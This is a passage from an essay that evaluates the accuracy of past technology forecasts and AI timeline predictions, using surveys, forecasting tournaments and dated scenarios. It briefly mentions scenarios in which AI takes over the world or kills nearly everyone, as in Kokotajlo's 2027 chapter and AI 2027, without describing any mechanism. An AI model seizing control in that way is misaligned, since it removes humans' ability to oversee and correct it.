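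Albright attributes the difference to steady trends. Computing and communication equipment was already getting better and cheaper in 1967, and continued to for the rest of the century. Cheaper equipment also let more people experiment, which produced more innovations. Kurzweil also did much better on computers than on medicine, so this pattern probably isn't unique to Kahn and Wiener.

A sceptic who answered "this won't happen by 2000" to every item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have scored about 55% and beaten them. In computing and communication, the same sceptic would have scored only about 20%. Kahn and Wiener therefore knew something about computing that the sceptic didn't, though an informed person in 1967 might have known it too, since large companies were already buying computers. Muehlhauser points out that a poll asking experts at the time how likely each innovation was would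 have supplied the missing baseline.

Kahn and Wiener, unusually, left clues to how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their main list. They called the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. On that reading, they must have thought the main-list innovations were more than 83% likely, but only 45% came true. If they had given every innovation on the main list a probability of 90%, their Brier score would be about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

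Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. Karnofsky agrees but thinks overconfidence is a separate failing from having nothing useful to predict. He observes that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting long-range predictions right but present them with far too much certainty. That certainty still matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to rely on a forecast. A reader who had planned around Kahn and Wiener's list at their stated confidence would have been wrong more than half the time.

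Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested a larger and more varied set against an explicit baseline. Mullins and other analysts at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments, industry groups and research institutes. *The Year 2000* was one of them. The analysts established the outcomes of 435 forecasts and used 423 for their statistics. They counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1991 and 2009.

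Every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, and forecasts based on trends beat those based on expert opinion. This is better evidence than any single futurist's hit rate that people can forecast more than ten years ahead. But an uninformed guess is a low standard, and an ordinary informed person might do much better. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts, but the 30% rule also gave them a wider margin of error.

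Mullins found that the forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to contradict the common belief that forecasters are too optimistic about dates. But analysts can measure an error in years only for events that have happened, so the average leaves out forecasts whose date has passed without the event happening, which were also too early.

### Luu's futurists

Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods work, and started with people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. None of them did well. For contrast, Luu added a few people remembered for being right.

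| Forecaster | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist and broadcaster | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan | 23 bets, by his own count | 100% |

Others on the list made too few checkable predictions for Luu to calculate a percentage. He found no correct predictions from Buckminster Fuller, the designer who popularized the geodesic dome, or from Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who expected many space colonies by about 2010. Most of the predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were too vague to score.

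Luu blames the failures on a few habits. Many of the futurists applied one favourite idea to everything. Kaku's was quantum physics. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but fibre optics, which he considered more "quantum", to survive. Toffler extrapolated exponential growth, for example in the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. Luu notes that Toffler tended to choose trends that were about to stop.

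Futurists could predict a trend correctly and still get its consequences wrong. Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Luu thinks most of the futurists knew their subjects only at the level of party conversation, so they couldn't work out what a trend would lead to.

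They also learned little from their errors. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wasn't on Wikipedia's list, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Luu found pessimists no more accurate than optimists, since both tended to assume that one force would outweigh all others.

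Yegge worked at Amazon when he made his predictions and wrote mainly about the software business he knew. He later said people had graded him too generously. Luu also admires internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which executives foresaw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system. The memos contain too few dates to score numerically.

The comparison between Yegge and the futurists is suggestive but weak evidence. Luu chose Yegge from memory because Yegge's predictions had turned out well, although Luu adds that Yegge stayed accurate afterwards. Yegge's score is based on only nine predictions, so changing one verdict moves it by 11 percentage points. Most of the predictions also looked only five to ten years ahead. Luu replies that the futurists did badly even on short-range predictions. That is a reasonable answer in Dixon's case, but it doesn't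 address the small sample.

Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, had excellent information about the industry when he said there was no chance of the iPhone gaining significant market share. Tetlock's experts knew their subjects too, but their forecasts were less accurate than simple extrapolation. Mullins and Albright also found support for using trends. This conflicts with Luu's account less than it seems to, because Mullins and Albright graded forecasts of whether a trend would continue or a technology would arrive, which a trend line can help with. Luu's futurists went on to predict how people would live as a result, and a trend line can be almost useless for that.

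### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky concludes that the record of past futurists is "fine", while Luu considers it poor. They disagree partly because they studied different people. Karnofsky relies mainly on the records of three novelists, and Luu on those of people who became known as futurists. Kurzweil is the only forecaster they both discuss. Karnofsky rates him between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because Karnofsky, unlike Luu, counts "weakly true" predictions as successes.

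Luu also objects to lenient scoring and counts near misses as wrong. Arb grouped them with ambiguous cases, which Karnofsky left out of his percentages. Counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. These scores are still several times those of Kaku and Dixon, so the treatment of near misses explains only a small part of the gap. Luu agrees that the novelists did better.

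A bigger problem may be that Arb was too lenient about what counted as a prediction. One passage it marked "unambiguously right" was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another said that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which was already happening. Luu would have excluded both. But Luu's rule that every part of a compound prediction must be true produces very low scores for writers who put several claims into one sentence.

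Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how to treat difficult predictions. Karnofsky accepts a moderate hit rate if the predictions were bold. Luu answers that bold misses deserve no credit when all the hits were safe. Somebody who gets 7 of 40 safe predictions right doesn't become a better forecaster by adding 22 wild ones that all fail. Luu's rule is sound, and forecasters can be roughly checked against it using Arb's figures. Heinlein fails because only one of his difficult predictions succeeded, while Asimov and Clarke pass unless hindsight inflated the difficulty ratings.

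Karnofsky can also make his case with weaker evidence than Luu needs. He was answering people who reject his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history because they think nobody can foresee anything so far ahead. He only has to show that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, and he says even a record like Heinlein's would be enough for readers to take the argument seriously. The studies by Arb, Albright and Mullins do support the modest claim that some people have made long-range predictions that weren't obvious and came true.

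These results give much less support to forecasts that a particular technology will arrive by a particular year. Arb noted that almost none of the novelists' predictions were of that kind. Of the 389 predictions it marked right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, dated and purely about technology. Eleven of those came true, a respectable result, but 18 predictions graded with hindsight do little to offset Kurzweil's failures or Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence.

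Karnofsky argues that recent AI forecasts should do better, because the forecasters spent thousands of hours weighing evidence, trained themselves in calibration and stated probabilities. Luu doubts that these habits help if the crucial input is a guess. In the model Cotra built at Open Philanthropy, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. Luu complains that nobody with deep knowledge of chips estimated that price drop. Stating probabilities still has a clear advantage over Kurzweil's practice, because graders can later compute a Brier score.

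### AI models as graders

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is one reason so few forecasters have a full score. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organization Sage tested whether AI models could do part of the work. Spicer gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models an article Asimov had written for the *Toronto Star* and asked them to find the predictions about technology and score them by Arb's rules.

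Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. In a representative run, the AI identified 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because they didn't seem to concern technology, and two about space that it may have merged with similar ones. GPT-4o was erratic, finding 6 to 17 predictions in the same text, while o1 found 12 to 17.

Ten predictions from one article are too few to establish how reliable the method is. Spicer also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's, which partly explains the agreement. Before the adjustments, the models were generally harsher than Arb. If Luu is right that Arb was too lenient, the adjustments may have made the grading less accurate.

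Both models are now well behind the best available, and better ones would probably find predictions more consistently. Researchers could then grade hundreds of forgotten writers from the same decades as Asimov or Kurzweil to get the baseline that all these studies except Mullins's lack. They would still have to gather the texts, which took five of Arb's eight person-weeks and which Spicer didn't try to automate.

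## What collections of AI timeline predictions show

Some researchers have collected dozens or thousands of people's predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. This lets them look for shared habits, such as always placing AI about twenty years away, and check whether experts' predictions differ from everyone else's.

### Simon, Minsky and Michie

The most famous early predictions came from founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote in the journal *Operations Research* that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov about thirty years after that deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory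 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

Both predictions failed. People often cite an even bolder one from 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him, so the book is better evidence of what he thought.

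Simon and Minsky's colleagues were generally more cautious than they were. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the results in *Nature* the following year. Almost none of them expected machines to reach the level of an adult human within ten years. The rest split fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. The median answer was therefore about fifty years, or 2022. That date has also passed, but much more recently than Simon's, which was 1985.

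### The database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a much larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong, who also organized the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each of the 95 timeline predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a source reported several experts' opinions, he used the median. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of machine, he kept that date. He had to guess how to read some phrases. "Within thirty years", for example, means 30 years if it is a deadline, but 15, the midpoint, if it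 is a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were later than 2100. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast. A common explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during the researcher's career.

Armstrong and Sotala found a similar cluster among 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts might share the same biases. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date fell before then. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could be counted only if it gave a date within 22 years. Long-range predictions therefore had little chance of appearing among the failures, whatever the forecasters' biases.

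Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for instance, seldom predict when a famous problem will be solved. Forecasters who rely on computing power assume that AI needs hard work but no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that these forecasters often didn't argue for this assumption.

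### The Maes-Garreau law

Another popular suspicion is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed people who had publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds onto a computer. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the predicted dates matched the years those people would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which he named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date still within their lifetimes.

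Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. Only 12 of these, or 22%, placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in the same window. The Maes-Garreau law therefore did not describe AI forecasters in general. It may still fit the group Maes looked at, since people who hope to upload their minds have an unusually personal interest in when AI arrives.

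### The spreadsheet error

The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was the result of a mistake. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, which used the same data for its own research. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each prediction had been reached, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", which matched the number of experts the paper reported comparing with 33 non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

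"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the forecast rested on the unexplained judgement of an expert, either the forecaster or someone else. A journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion would therefore count as an expert, while an AI researcher who gave reasons would not. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was in the expert group, and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were in the non-expert group. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both because the database held several of their predictions. Given this overlap, the similarity between the two groups' dates is not surprising.

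Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence, as opposed to narrower problems in AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

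The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong warned that the data are extremely sparse. Futurists resemble AGI researchers more than other AI researchers. Every group except "everyone else" still tends to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, so the correction removed the claim about expertise but mostly preserved the finding that predictions cluster in that range. The correction did not show that experts are more accurate, because two groups can give different dates and both be wrong, and most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

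Shah and colleagues repeated the original claim in their Google DeepMind paper in April 2025, nine years after Grace's post corrected it. Armstrong and colleagues had also repeated it in 2014, but before anyone knew about the mistake. Nobody has published the comparison with the experts correctly identified, so there is still no good basis for relying on the claim.

### Who publishes a date

Any collection of published predictions also suffers from a selection effect. A forecast of AI in twenty years makes an exciting book, so people who expect that are more likely to publish their views than people who expect AI in two centuries or have no idea when it will arrive.

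Collections of published predictions can be heavily skewed if researchers who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI in 20 years and the other 80 expect it in 60. If half of the first group publish a date but only one in twenty of the second group does, the collection will contain ten predictions of 20 years and four of 60. The median prediction will be 20 years, although four-fifths of the researchers expect 60. The effect is probably smaller in practice. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that the statements were earlier by less than a decade at the median.

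Selection also affects who becomes an AGI researcher, because people are more likely to work on a goal they think they can reach. Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, asking when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the results. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people at a conference on AGI, 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of a Greek AI association. The medians for a 90% chance were further apart, at 2065, 2080 and 2093 respectively.

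However, selection alone would favour the nearest dates, because they are the most exciting, yet relatively few of the 95 predictions are for the next five or ten years. Something else must discourage forecasters from choosing such early dates, plausibly the fear of being proved wrong quickly and publicly.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reduces this problem by including people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The table gives the year by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of this.

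| Survey | Respondents | Year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over one year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two conferences to six in 2023, so a different mix of respondents could account for part of the change, although the questions were mostly identical. The estimate for the full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

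A jump of 48 years in fourteen months suggests that many respondents had no firm opinion. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question without changing the milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The method of combining the answers can also change the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve through the three points, then merge thousands of curves into one, and both steps require judgement. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, for example, the median date was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because a few respondents chose dates thousands of years away and nobody could choose a date in the past.

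People who reply to a survey may also differ from those who ignore it, and only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that researchers with strong views about the future of AI were keener to answer.

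AI Impacts has also released the 2024 survey, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents still badly underestimated at least one kind of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Armstrong and Sotala had used famous mathematical problems to illustrate how hard it is to predict a new idea.

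### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on precise questions, many of which can be settled within a few years, so the organizers can score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, recruited 169 people for the largest tournament about threats to humanity, held in 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments on world events.

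By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. Three questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The specialists had given AI's actual results chances of 21%, 25% and 44%, while the superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. A fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which the specialists had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

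If each of these is treated as a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is about 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But four questions are a small sample, and one unexpected advance in language models could have caused all four errors. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups, much like the experts in Tetlock's earlier research, failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

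The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So a general reluctance to predict change doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most of them were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the top AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also close on a machine-learning research test, somewhat too high on a programming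 test and too low on two other tests. They did worse outside the tests, underestimating AI companies' revenue by almost half and greatly overestimating how worried Americans would be about technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared its forecasts with the results. He had predicted that AI would score 23% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year before that deadline. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a forecast of just 60% by 2030 was enough to place a superforecaster among the most optimistic quarter.

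These are the directions in which the various groups have erred:

| Group | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and superforecasters, 2022 | AI scores on three standard tests | 7% to 44% chance of the scores achieved | Achieved | Expected AI too late |
| The same people | Price of renewable hydrogen in 2024, per kilogram | $3.50 and $4.50 | $7.50 | Expected cheap hydrogen too soon |
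| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematical problem | About 2054 | 2026 | Expected it too late |
| Respondents to the 2025 survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Expected too little |
| The same respondents | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Expected too much |
| Superforecasters, by Todd's account | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Expected too little |

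Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic about AI. Things they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. He concludes that almost everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. This is fair for the past few years, but Simon and Minsky had earlier expected progress to be faster than it was, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would not correct AI forecasts.

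Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, based on a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful mental work in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI by roughly 2057 (80% of the 62.5% chance they imply with it).

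The experts' headline date was 24 years away, as it was in the 2023 survey of researchers, and within the old cluster of 16 to 25 years. This may be a coincidence, and careful reasoning can also lead to a date twenty-odd years away. But the panel had good reason to doubt its sense of how fast AI was improving. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured one model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

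Even so, a forecaster who is wrong about tests may still be right about AGI. Someone can expect rapid progress on tests but think they measure only a small part of what people do at work. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about the coming year than those who expected it later. The 2022 tournament also found almost no connection between people's accuracy on the questions scored so far and their views on long-term risks. On one of its later questions, whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

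## Dated AI scenarios since 2021 and the sceptics' dated predictions

Since 2021 some forecasters have written connected scenarios rather than answering separate questions, as in surveys and tournaments. These scenarios describe AI progress year by year, or even month by month, until machines outperform people. The best known are by Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who have both worked at OpenAI. Two prominent sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, have also made dated predictions, which can be tested in the same way.

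### How the newer forecasts work

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that followed from it as if it had happened, and so on to 2026. He contrasted this with ordinary stories, in which the writer chooses an ending and then arranges events to reach it. Later forecasters use more numbers. They extrapolate the computation companies use to train AI, or the length of the tasks AI can complete, and give probabilities for a few milestones. Some also publish their models and revise their dates every few months.

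These habits correct several faults of the older books. Kurzweil's readers had to wait ten years to check his chapter on 2009, but readers of a monthly scenario can start checking it almost at once. Forecasts with stated probabilities can be given a Brier score when the date arrives. Published revisions also show whether a forecaster is responding to evidence or just postponing the date. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this is much the same prediction with a later date.

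Nobody can yet check the most important claims. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to test anyone's calibration. A forecaster could be right about AI companies' revenue next year and still be wrong about whether superintelligence follows.

Detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario makes twenty independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. It would therefore be unfair to call a scenario a failure because one event didn't happen. But vivid detail also makes a story more convincing, so readers can easily believe it more than its author does.

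### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote his scenario more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These are some of his main claims:

| Claim | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train large models to work as chatbots, and people pay for them | 2022 | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, with a paid version three months later |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | About right, by outside estimates |
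| Public excitement about AI fades | 2024 | It didn't |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Controls began in late 2022 |
| Developers gain more from running models longer than from making them bigger | 2025 | OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared in September 2024 |
| AI assistants do valuable work, but economic growth hasn't sped up | 2026 | Broadly right |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into four political territories | 2026 | Nothing on that scale |

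Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions, including the date of the export controls and the propaganda. Its author, Scott Alexander, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, and he omits other exceptions. Kokotajlo had Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. He hardly mentioned programming, which became one of the most important uses of AI, and he expected AI to still produce almost no useful research ideas in 2025.

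Even so, this is a strong record for five years of such specific forecasts. His best prediction was that developers would get better results by letting models work for longer before answering. He made it in 2021, when most of the excitement was about making models bigger.

Kokotajlo expected critics to point to his errors, and challenged them to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. It is reasonable to ask for such a baseline, but nobody has graded a set of rival scenarios from that year. He wrote his for a workshop on such scenarios, and it probably became the famous one partly because it turned out well, so a fair comparison would include the forgotten ones.

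The scenario also stops just before its most important claim. Kokotajlo later commented that AI takes over the world in his unfinished chapter on 2027, and that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029. He thought many readers who expected AI to take more than twenty years had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. The success of his predictions up to 2026 is some evidence for the trends behind that ending, but much weaker evidence for the takeover, which also depends on what goals AI systems would have and whether people could stop them.

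### Scoring one prediction fairly

Kokotajlo's prediction about the board game Diplomacy got the details wrong but was largely right in direction. Players negotiate alliances and often betray each other, so a program needs both language and strategy. He predicted that AI would match human experts at the game in 2025. He expected developers to put a large general-purpose model inside a bigger system and train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He also predicted that a million people would join a website to play against it, and that in 2026 the same technology would finally make AI assistants useful.

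Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, in November 2022. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program, and Kokotajlo conceded that the method was less general than he had expected. Useful assistants did arrive, but companies developed them mainly by training models on programming, mathematics and computer use.

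A strict grader could mark the whole passage false because AI succeeded in a different year than Kokotajlo predicted. That would penalize him for giving a year at all, and for expecting slower progress than occurred. A lenient grader could call the passage "right in direction" and overlook his mistaken account of how assistants would develop.

It is fairer to list the separate claims before checking outcomes, then report the date error in years. Judged this way, Kokotajlo was right that AI would play Diplomacy at a high level by 2025, though his date was about three years late, and he was partly right about the method. He was wrong about the website and about Diplomacy leading to assistants, but right that assistants would be useful by 2026.

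A forecast deserves credit for being right in direction only if the direction could have turned out wrong. "AI will get better at games" was too safe a prediction in 2021 to deserve much credit. Kokotajlo deserves credit for his broader claim that language models combined with reinforcement learning would produce systems able to carry out long tasks, because many researchers doubted it at the time.

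### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He used "AGI" to mean models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, a narrower standard than matching people across most intellectual work.

Aschenbrenner measured progress in factors of ten of "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation counts as one factor of ten. He estimated that hardware and spending roughly tripled training computation each year, or about half a factor of ten, and that better algorithms added another half, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year.

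*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, summarizes Aschenbrenner's argument that five orders of magnitude separated GPT-2, released in 2019, from GPT-4, released in 2023, and that a similar increase was possible by 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so he expected another jump of that size to produce something like an expert. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as turning chatbots into agents that can use tools.

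The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is converting factors of ten into human ages. He could be right about how much computation companies would use and still be wrong about what it would achieve, since nobody has shown that five factors of ten always bring the same improvement. GPT-4 could pass exams that most students fail while failing at tasks a child can manage, so "high-school student" was only a loose description of it.

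*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment in AI had grown faster than he expected, and an earlier audit by Nathan Delisle had found the growth rate he gave for effective compute roughly right. The grader also accepts his claim that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, citing a score of about 83% on a test of professional work. The grader discloses using Anthropic's Claude for much of the research and running a website that tracks the predictions.

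Aschenbrenner's clear error was about open models, which anyone can download. He expected them to fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the leaders. The most advanced models are still proprietary, as one reader pointed out, but a lead of a few months is a poor basis for the lasting advantage Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy to give the United States.

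The scorecard also describes AI revenue as far behind Aschenbrenner's rough forecast of $100 billion a year, but that assessment was out of date almost immediately. By Todd's account, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July 2026. Aschenbrenner had suggested that a single large company might reach it in mid-2026, so he was too optimistic by perhaps a factor of two.

His main prediction remains open until the end of 2027. In mid-2026 the grader found that AI was strong at programming but had not shown it could complete a research project alone. METR's November finding that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic brings the prediction closer to coming true, but human researchers would still have work to do even after a large speed-up. Whatever happens, the prediction can't be scored as a probability, because "strikingly plausible" doesn't specify one.

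### "AI 2027" and its first results

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They based it on extrapolated trends, wargames and comments from experts. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027, and its AI then speeds up AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of that year. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people slow down in time to keep control.

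AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed forecast in the scenario. This figure measures pace rather than the share of predictions that came true, so 50% would mean that events were taking twice as long as predicted. For example, the scenario had a leading company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so progress on that measure ran at roughly a third of the predicted speed.

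| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
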